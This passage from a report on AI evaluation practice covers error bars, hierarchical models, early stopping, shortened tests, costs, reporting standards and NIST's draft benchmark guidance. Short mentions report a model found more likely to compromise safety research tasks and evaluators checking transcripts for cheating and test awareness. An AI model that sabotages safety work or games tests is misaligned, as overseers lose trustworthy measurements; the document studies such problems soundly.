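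Asking each question more than once reduces noise only up to a point. With 198 questions, the size of the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest gap between two models that an evaluator can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited repeats would lower it only to 6.6, because the result still depends on which questions were chosen. Miller also advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce noise. This makes answers more consistent, but it can make scores vary more between questions, and it changes the model's behaviour.

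A leaderboard of ten agents involves 45 pairwise comparisons, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would seem to differ at the usual 5% threshold. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, corrected for this and found no significant difference between any two of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified or on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest gap between neighbouring agents was 1.4 points, but the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was about 6.3 points. They recommend grouping agents into tiers instead of ranking them.

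A benchmark can sometimes separate agents better without more items if it records how well they did, not just whether they passed. On ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, the top ten agents fell into three tiers by contest score. When Dong and colleagues counted only whether each agent matched the median human, all ten fell into a single tier. Recording how well agents did helps mainly when most of them already pass. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, the pass-or-fail score separated the agents slightly better.

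### These items, or all items like them

The right error bar also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST report AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular items in the test, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all items like them.

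If a model always solves half the items on a 100-item test and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others, its expected score is 75%. With five runs per item, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and 3.0 for generalised accuracy.

For benchmark accuracy, only the 50 uncertain items add error. One attempt at such an item has a variance of 0.25, and averaging five attempts reduces it to 0.05, so the standard error is √(50 × 0.05) / 100. For generalised accuracy, the evaluator also has to allow for the choice of items, since another sample might have contained 60 uncertain ones. The differences between items have a variance of 0.0625, and run-to-run randomness adds an average of 0.025, so the standard error is √(0.0875 / 100).

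| Runs per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 points |

An engineer checking whether an update damaged a model needs only benchmark accuracy, but anyone making a claim about a model's knowledge of chemistry needs generalised accuracy. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Treating the 500 answers as independent gives an error estimate of 1.9 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

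### Generalised linear mixed models

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard tool in other sciences. In its simplest form:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − item's difficulty

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 for a 50% chance and about 1.4 for an 80% chance. This scale keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The method is "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each model but treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a larger population.

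NIST tried this method on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, shows that on GPQA Diamond the method gave nearly the same accuracy estimates as simple averaging, but with narrower intervals.

The analysis also produced difficulty estimates, which had little relation to the GPQA Diamond question writers' own difficulty labels. Such estimates can help evaluators find faulty questions. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The average alone doesn't show that the models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each fallacy question, or that their success varied more across the table questions.

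The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. Analysts commonly assume that item difficulties follow a bell curve, and the simple form above also assumes that each item is equally difficult for every model. The second assumption would be false if one model had seen half the items in training. NIST notes that the method offers some ways to check its assumptions.

### HiBayES and very small samples

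Agent tests often have too few runs for formulas designed for large samples. If an agent solves three tasks out of three, the first formula in this section gives a standard error of zero, even though the agent might fail a fourth. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) introduces a software package of the same name that UK AISI developed for such cases.

HiBayES treats evaluation results as a hierarchy, with repeated runs grouped into items, items into benchmarks, and benchmarks into broader domains. The analyst first states which values seem plausible (the prior), then updates the prior with the data. The result is a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability if the statistical model and prior are right.

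The estimate for each group also draws on data from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose an agent solves about 60% of tasks in most categories but all four tasks in a new one. The new category's data alone would give an estimate of 100%. If the other categories are similar enough to one another that their average counts as much as six tasks in the new one, a simplified version of partial pooling gives (4 + 0.6 × 6) / (4 + 6), or 76%. With 40 successes out of 40, the estimate would be 95%, because the category's own data would outweigh the rest.

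In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items right. Averaging over all the items gives about 78%, mostly because there are more reasoning items. HiBayES puts the overall ability about midway between the two domains because it gives them equal weight. An evaluator could make the same choice without Bayesian statistics, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that a reliable standard error would then be harder to get.

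They also recommend treating two models as equivalent if one model's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is less convincing. A model with few results has a very wide interval, which can contain almost any other model's interval without showing that the two are equally good. It is safer to calculate an interval for the difference between the models and check that it contains only differences too small to matter.

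A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared HiBayES with three other methods. When the amount of data from an agent benchmark changed, HiBayES's estimates of the effect of more reasoning changed only a quarter as much as those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results at random. This stability is useful, but a strong prior can also keep a wrong estimate stable. According to the paper, evaluators still rarely use hierarchical models.

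### Knowing when to stop

Evaluators usually decide in advance how many times to repeat each item, but some items need far fewer repeats than others. UK AISI's optstop, a free tool that works with Inspect, checks the results during the evaluation and stops sampling when it has enough data. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) describes two stopping rules. The main one stops sampling once the credible interval is narrow enough, for example five points wide. The other stops when more data no longer narrows the interval, so it saves money but doesn't guarantee the precision the evaluator asked for.

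Both rules apply to the repeats of one item and to whole groups of items. If a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. This delays stopping and gives rare successes more chance to appear.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, with three types of score and three levels of performance. Each planned evaluation had about 200 items and ten runs per item. The tool would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. The scores from the shortened evaluations differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

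These savings are relative to a plan that repeats items many times, so an evaluator who runs each item once has less to cut. The 97% saving came from stopping after 54 of 2,000 trials, so the shortened evaluation covered at most 54 of the 200 items. That may be enough to estimate an average, but it can't reveal a rare failure in the items that weren't run. In a separate simulation of pass-or-fail tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a shadow mode that evaluators can use first, in which optstop completes the full evaluation and reports what it would have saved.

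### Shorter tests

Another way to save money is to use fewer items. Item response theory, from educational testing, helps to choose them. A common version, which *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) applies to agent benchmarks, is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability. Researchers estimate a and b from the results of earlier models. The information an item provides about ability is a²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. An item the model has a 50% chance of solving provides about five times as much information as an equally discriminating item it has a 95% chance of solving.

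*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes two ways to choose test items. A short fixed test includes items that are informative at different ability levels. An adaptive test updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer and picks the next item to match, so different models get different questions.

Selecting questions carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a method that reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. A random sample of 100 would typically be off by three or four points. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), an adaptive method reached 90% agreement with the full results of one safety benchmark using 0.1% of its items, but on another benchmark random selection worked just as well.

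Ling, Lin and colleagues reviewed 119 papers in *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) and found no test compression ratio that is safe everywhere. Methods that learn from earlier models may work poorly on a much stronger one, and simple random sampling can then be competitive. A shortened test may also preserve the overall ranking but reverse the order of two close models. Parupudi's study of 26 harness setups found that compression tends to keep the items whose results change with the setup.

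Agent benchmarks are harder to shorten because they have fewer tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) kept only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings, but predictions of the scores became much less accurate with new scaffolds. A shortened test can therefore help a developer choose between agents, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether an agent has crossed a safety threshold.

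Evaluators can also stop individual runs early. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a program on past runs to predict whether an agent would succeed, and ended each run once the prediction was confident enough. This saved 13–26% of the steps but changed agents' scores by one or two points on average, more than the gap between most adjacent entries at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

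### What evaluations cost

Shi and colleagues also collected the costs, as of June 2026, of running three leading models once through five benchmarks with the same scaffold:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest model | Most expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | $715 | $935 |
| SWT-bench | 500 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 | 54 | $64 | $674 |
| GAIA | 165 | $122 | $1,305 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 517 | $641 | $2,270 |

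Four of the five benchmarks test programming, and the fifth, GAIA, tests general assistants. Running all five once costs about $2,700 to $5,700, depending on the model. Eight runs of each would cost about $22,000 to $46,000 per model, and a developer who tests every change to an agent has to pay again each time.

Costs also depend heavily on the scaffold. In Ndzomga's figures for seven benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, the median costs for one run add up to $790 and the highest to more than $7,600. Paying more doesn't necessarily bring a better score. In one comparison on 300 web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 scored 40% and one that cost $171 scored 42%, a difference in score well within the margin of error.

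The most expensive tests have agents do research. One evaluation on PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500, according to Hugging Face's article. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models once on nine benchmarks, and running every test eight times would cost about $320,000. The leaderboard has paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

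The article argues that money now limits academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists before technical ability does. This doesn't apply to every evaluation, since a cheap model can complete τ-bench's airline tasks for 31 cents. A university group can often still afford to test a leading model once, but it is much less likely to afford the repeated runs on long tasks that would show whether a small lead is real. Reliable comparisons of the strongest agents therefore increasingly depend on their developers and a few well-funded institutions. The article calls for evaluators to share complete results so that others don't pay for the same runs again.

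### What no error bar can repair

Paying for more test questions of the same kind doesn't correct a biased sample. Suppose a health service tests its assistant on 10,000 English questions and gets 80%, with a 95% interval of ±0.8 points. If half of patients' questions are in Welsh and the assistant answers only 50% of those correctly, its accuracy in use is 65%, well outside the interval. Testing another 90,000 English questions would narrow the interval but leave it centred near 80%.

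Faulty grading causes the same problem. When Dong and colleagues used stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent lost 17.7% of its passes. That share differed between agents by about two points, while neighbours on the leaderboard typically scored 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The usual error bars leave out grading errors because they are calculated as if every recorded pass were correct.

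Statistics also cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A million new problems like those in GSM8K would give a very precise score, but only for school mathematics.

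## What evaluators publish about their results

Many published results are just a number in a table. Readers need more detail than that to look for grading errors, a misleading error bar or an unsuitable test.

### What one score leaves open

In April 2026, the company Writer tested Kimi-K2-Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. The model scored 84.3%. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the record of this test, which includes the model's name, the source of the questions, the metric, and the harness with its version number. The section for generation settings is empty, and the score has no error estimate.

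| Detail | What a reader can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell whether Writer wanted a fair comparison or the highest score the model could reach |
| Items | Check the answer key, or tell the Diamond questions from the full GPQA set of 448 |
| Prompt | Know whether the model saw worked examples, and what form its answer had to take |
| Model version | Test the same model, not an updated or compressed copy |
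| Scaffold | Know whether the model could search the web or run code |
| Budget | Tell whether a token limit cut off some answers |
| Grader | Know whether a correct answer in an unexpected form counted |
| Raw outputs | Find scoring errors, or make a paired comparison with another model |
| Uncertainty | Judge whether a model with 87% is really better |

Readers can sometimes work out a missing detail from the score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and the exact score in the record equals 167 out of 198, so Writer probably ran each question once. If so, the 95% interval is about 79% to 89%. Readers can't work out the prompt or the token limit this way.

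Evaluators can state a test's purpose in a few sentences. In an update to its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI explains that it built one safety test around conversations its existing models handled badly. Without that explanation, a reader could easily mistake the test's error rates for those of ordinary use.

### Every Eval Ever

Evaluators who do publish these details put them in papers, blog posts, leaderboards and log files, in formats that don't match. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public database that the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers and practitioners, launched in February 2026. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, describe what one record holds. It is a structured text file for a single evaluation run, with up to five parts:

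- the source, including who ran the test and whether they also built the model
- the model, and the service or software that ran it
- the generation settings, such as temperature
- the results, with the metric's range, its direction and any measure of uncertainty
- optionally, a second file with the prompt, reply and score for each item, or an agent's tool calls

Readers need to know whether higher or lower scores are better, because a score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, and poor on a programming test. A metric's name can also be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and Llama-2-7B's is 5.5 when calculated per token and 8.8 per word.

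Converters read the logs of HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect, and copy each value into the matching field of the shared format. Contributors have added converters for several leaderboards. If a log contains results for individual items, the converter also writes the second file. A program then checks that the required fields are present and hold the right type of data. Most fields are optional, because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results.

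Nobody can overwrite an accepted record. The conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, for example, are both in the database.

By May 2026, the database held over 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats. The number of results has since reached about 229,000, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Contributors can now send some of their scores to a model's page on Hugging Face, with a link to the full record. The model's author can hide scores on that page, but the record stays in the database. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* estimates that reproducing the collected results would cost up to $370,000, not counting agents, reasoning models or repeated runs.

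Item-level records can help explain why two average scores differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with HELM's own, item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs used different examples despite identical selection instructions, because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. On another, the replies in HELM's records from a model called Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text that scored low.

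Most scores in the collection also come with little information. In 98% of results, the platform that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. IBM Research contrasts this with temperature, which it says providers disclose less than 25% of the time. However, the platform figure counts every result equally, while the temperature figure seems to be an average over the 31 formats. When both are averaged over formats, the disclosure rates are almost the same, at 27% for the platform and 23% for temperature.

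### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, which the same coalition introduced in June 2026, combines these records with information about the benchmarks and models. Reuel and colleagues collected 730 recommendations from 52 papers to decide what a good report should contain. They also interviewed people who run or use evaluations (10 according to the paper's abstract, 12 according to its list of participants).

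The resulting schema has 28 fields. Software fills most of them from Every Eval Ever and from descriptions of benchmarks that a language model extracts from papers and dataset pages, so evaluators don't have to complete another form. The site then calculates four signals:

| Signal | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Whether settings needed to rerun the test are missing |
| Completeness | The share of the 28 fields filled in for a benchmark |
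| Provenance and risk | Who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and which risks relate to the benchmark |
| Comparability | Whether scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

The signals, none of which is a grade, show researchers exactly which fields are missing and give policymakers a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model.

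Reuel and colleagues applied the signals to about 102,000 results, covering 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce the result. The check was lenient. It required only the temperature and the output limit, plus two more details for agents, so a result could pass without any record of its prompt.

The site now uses a broader check. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* lists eight details, including the harness version, the test set and the number of attempts, and counts only those that apply to a given run. The coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of 134,652 results lack at least one of these details. Both the check and the collection have changed since the earlier figure of 96.5%, so the drop doesn't show that reporting has improved.

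Developers' own results had the least detail. In the 180 cases where both the developer and someone else had reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the other records contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures describe the database, which may contain less than the evaluator published. A developer might explain the settings in a long report, and a leaderboard might copy only the score. HELM, for example, publishes item-by-item results, but a HELM record in the paper lists the harness version as unknown. The 96.5% is therefore good evidence that people can't rerun tests from these records alone, but weaker evidence that evaluators never disclosed the settings.

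The completeness figure needs even more caution. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, or three of the 28 fields, but this mostly reflects which benchmarks the software had processed. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in the collection had an automatically extracted description. Among the benchmarks in GPT-5's profile, those with such a description scored 93% and the rest scored 11%.

Few results have an independent check. Results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark came from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. GPT-5's scores on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organisations.

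Some of the disagreements may not be real. In a test on 200 benchmark names, the software that matches different names for the same benchmark was right only 77.4% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro in one organisation's test and 61.8% in another's. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the scores could come from two different models. The 5% threshold is also the same for tests of any length. On a test with 30 questions, a difference of two correct answers exceeds it.

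### Reports on dangerous capabilities

Several other proposals set out what a report should contain. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate format with a similar name. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on an audit's background and design choices, because companies under audit have an incentive to influence what the report includes.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and describe it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). It covers benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse and has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline such as human experts' performance, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria apply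 only if people graded the answers, and others only if a model did. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a report can meet all of them even if the test it describes is poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the three reports met 16 of the 23 criteria counted, in full or in part. No single test came close to that. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

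The o3 report shows how much a test's format can matter. It includes a multiple-choice test on solving problems in virology laboratories, with one correct option per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, the group behind the test, recommends a harder version that requires selecting every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But readers of the report had no way of knowing that the easier format might hide a difference.

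All three auditors had helped write STREAM, and the companies published their reports before the standard existed. The auditors also chose companies that were already relatively open. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a comparison of seven developers, lists "None" for biological and chemical tests of DeepSeek's R1.

Newer audits of system cards, the long reports that developers publish with their models, found similar gaps. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software, others on very large amounts of computing or on settings that the public service doesn't offer. The centre found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It says Anthropic discloses more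 about contamination than those companies do, but less than it used to.

Simula also objects that the card puts a reassuring headline above UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

Published corrections help anyone who tries to repeat a test. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same models, the company corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on the benchmark Vending-Bench from "max" to "high" two days after publication. Anyone who followed the first version to reproduce the best score would have used the wrong setting.

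Two further audits examined individual claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims by 12 developers and could verify 21% directly from the published information. The usual obstacles were vague wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what the evaluator had used. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from Hugging Face model cards and HELM reports, and found 38.1% of all claims and 26.3% of safety claims well supported. The two audits used different scales and different kinds of documents, so the gap between 21% and 38.1% is weak evidence of who reports better.

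### What evaluators hold back

Full disclosure would make results easier to check, but published test items can end up in training data, and readers could use a detailed account of a successful jailbreak to repeat it. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government paper in a series by members of the International Network, recommends openness by default and "selective disclosure" where openness is risky. Evaluators should at least publish the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. They may need to withhold dangerous test material, attack methods, and items that could leak into training data.

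How much to share also depends on the reader. The public needs enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more under suitable controls, and the developer may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

One compromise is to keep the test items private and publish the method. In a report on models it tested before their release, SecureBio identifies the version, the reasoning setting, the number of benchmarks and the format of the questions. Readers can judge from this whether the test was relevant and gave the model a fair chance to show its ability, but they can't check the answer key.

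Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 describes a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether the test measures factual recall or the ability to plan. They suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed. This would help a little, but the evaluator would choose the question, and one good question doesn't show that the other 32 are sound.

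Evaluators can also publish some of the items and keep the rest. If a model does much better on the public part, it may have seen those items in training. This is hard to detect with a small test. Suppose an evaluator publishes 100 of 200 equally difficult items, and a model that has seen none of them has an 80% chance of answering each correctly. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 11 points between its scores on the two halves. ISED Canada adds that developers can use published items to generate similar training questions, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share, which leaves outsiders with fewer items to inspect.

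Under STREAM, a developer may leave the most sensitive details out of its report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement. Readers can't repeat the check themselves, so they have to rely on the body's competence and independence.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much the public should learn from reviews that developers host. The options range from publishing nothing, to confirming only that a review took place, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to let reviewers in, but then nobody outside can even ask what the review found. For a summary, the paper suggests giving the developer a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the reviewer keeps control of the text. A summary takes less work to prepare and clear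 of sensitive information than a detailed report, but gives readers less evidence for challenging the reviewer's conclusions.

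## Written standards for running evaluations

Reporting formats such as STREAM cover what evaluators should disclose about a test. Written standards for running the test come in three kinds, which differ mainly in the consequences of ignoring them.

Voluntary guidance usually comes from a single public body. One example is NIST AI 800-2, a US draft on benchmark testing, which evaluators don't have to follow. Consensus standards come from committees that vote on the text. The best known are those of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies that publish their AI standards jointly. These are also voluntary, but a customer can require them in a contract. The third kind is a code attached to a law, such as the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. A company can refuse to sign the code, but the Act still requires it to evaluate its most powerful models.

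Government purchasing can give guidance more force even when its text stays the same. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US government departments, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A supplier that wants a contract therefore has good reason to test its product the way NIST recommends.

### How long a standard takes

An ISO standard begins as a proposal to a committee of national standards bodies. If they accept it, experts write a working draft, the committee comments on it, and the national bodies get 12 weeks to vote on a nearly final text. It passes if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years.

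Late standards can delay a law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready.

Guidance from one agency is faster, but companies can still release new models while people are reading the draft. NIST gave the public 60 days to comment on AI 800-2. According to NIST's news list, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 59 days later, on 14 August.

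NIST started a pilot in March 2025 to speed up consensus standards by writing "zero drafts", which give a committee a full text to start from. This can shorten the writing, but the committee still has to negotiate and vote. One of the first two topics is AI testing. In NIST's outline, an organisation derives requirements from its objectives and then chooses methods, allowing for some requirements that can be tested in theory but not in practice.

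Governments also have interests in what the standards say. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the tasks of the centre, formerly called CAISI, include helping industry develop voluntary standards, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and working with NIST staff to ensure US dominance of international standards. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.)

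### What NIST AI 800-2 recommends

The centre released the draft on 30 January 2026. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI, and it covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers such tests most useful when tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less useful when the judgement is subjective or a person takes part in the task.

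The draft has nine practices in three stages:

| Practice | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Define the objective | Write down the construct and how people will use the result |
| 1.2 Select benchmarks | Record what each one measures, and whether it measures the construct directly or stands in for it |
| 2.1 Design the protocol | Weigh comparability, realism, cost and the effort to get the model's best performance |
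| 2.2 Write the code | Follow good software practice, such as labelling versions |
| 2.3 Run the test | Track the results |
| 2.4 Debug | Look for common faults |
| 3.1 Analyse | Give standard errors or confidence intervals |
| 3.2 Share | Publish details of the test, and consider item-level results |
| 3.3 Make qualified claims | Stay within what the benchmark covers |

The publisher from the first section, which wants a tutor for ten-year-olds, could follow these steps with GSM8K. The publisher's objective would be good explanations, but GSM8K's scoring rule checks only the final number, so under practice 1.2 the publisher would have to record that the benchmark is only a proxy. Under practice 3.3 it could claim that the model solves school word problems, but not that the model teaches well.

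NIST singles out internet access as an especially important part of the protocol because a model that can search the web may find the answers. UK AISI's incident six months later gave evaluators a second reason to restrict internet access.

The draft covers the same two sources of statistical variation as NIST AI 800-3: the model's randomness and the choice of items. It also warns that an error bar may leave out the effect of prompt format, which was large in Parupudi's study of harnesses.

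Some of the practices, such as releasing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour, are labelled "emerging", meaning that evaluators haven't yet settled on them. NIST asked commenters which practices belonged in this group.

Comments closed on 31 March 2026. No final version seems to have come out by early December, and the International Network's July document still cited the January draft. Readers therefore can't yet see whether the comments led to changes. NIST said it didn't plan to publish the comments, so outsiders know only the objections that commenters released themselves.

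### What commenters objected to

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft concentrates on capability and includes too little on reliability. It draws on Rabanser and colleagues' study of agent reliability, which covered 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. It also points out that NIST's own risk management framework already treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthy AI.

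The researchers want NIST to add reliability to the principles for designing a protocol. Evaluators would run every task several times (the researchers use five), reword the instructions, and introduce faults such as a tool that stops responding. Evaluators would also ask the agent how confident it is and compare that confidence with the outcome, a step the researchers found missing from the draft.

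NIST treats the number of runs as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. Five runs cost about five times as much as one, a serious objection for the organisations short of money that NIST had in mind. Five runs also tend to reveal only fairly common failures. An agent that fails a task 10% of the time has a 59% chance of succeeding in all five runs, and one that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance. Repeated runs would still show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which would help a developer find the fault.

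The researchers also found that a faulty answer key can distort measures of confidence more than it distorts measures of accuracy. Suppose an agent is 95% confident on each of 20 tasks and solves 19 of them, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If the key is wrong on three of the tasks it solved, its accuracy appears to be 80% and the agent looks badly overconfident. When the researchers removed known grading errors from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

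They endorse releasing transcripts and want NIST to call this a prerequisite for judging safety. On τ-bench, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models, which a final score couldn't have revealed.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, tried out the draft by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending homes, or steered buyers towards particular areas by race. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, concludes that the highest-stakes decisions come in the first stage, when the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator can follow all the later practices without ever testing for discrimination.

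The signatories want tests for two kinds of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment. Disparate treatment means the model responds differently to otherwise identical requests from people in different protected groups. Disparate impact means a rule applied to everyone harms one group more than others. In a segregated city, for example, a model that always recommends homes near the buyer's present address could keep racial groups apart even if race plays no part in its recommendations.

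They also ask NIST to involve legal and compliance staff, advise on what to do when a test finds harm, and call for monitoring after deployment. NFHA's experience supports combining automated tests with human review, since a manual check of its data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also found that long-term monitoring can break down if a provider withdraws the grading model.

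In several of their requests, the signatories ask NIST to "require" something, which voluntary guidance can't do. Agencies could require these tests through contracts or regulation, however, and a definition from NIST would make such rules easier to write. The signatories also argue convincingly that models may do well because benchmarks omit many patterns of discrimination. They present this as a point about contamination, but in this report's terms it is a gap in coverage, and keeping test items secret wouldn't close it.

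The Box Commons, a smaller commenter, objects to NIST's choice of audience. Its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) notes that people increasingly use evaluation results for certification, regulatory compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to consider these non-technical readers.

### The International Network's document

The Network's members completed their first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That document explicitly builds on NIST's draft. The US centre had hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST reports that the preliminary consensus there reflected many of its own efforts. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

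The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, especially new ones who use existing tests. Its sequence is roughly this:

1. State the purpose of the evaluation and define the construct, including anything left out.
2. Survey the available benchmarks, read some items by hand, and check their difficulty, quality and risk of contamination.
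3. Design the protocol. The scoring must be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to see each model at its best.
4. Run elicitation experiments on items that won't count towards the final result.
5. Write the code in separate parts, with version numbers.
6. Start with small runs, then run the full test and keep the logs of both the model and the grader.
7. Debug throughout, by reading transcripts and looking for refusals, cheating and signs that the model suspects a test.

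For the fourth step, the Network suggests dividing the items into three sets: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported result. On a small benchmark, this leaves very few questions for the result. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the final set would have between 40 and 59. With 50 questions, a score of 80% has a 95% interval of about 11 points either way, compared with less than 6 points for the full set. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large tuning set. With a small benchmark, an evaluator could tune on similar questions from elsewhere and keep the whole benchmark for the result.

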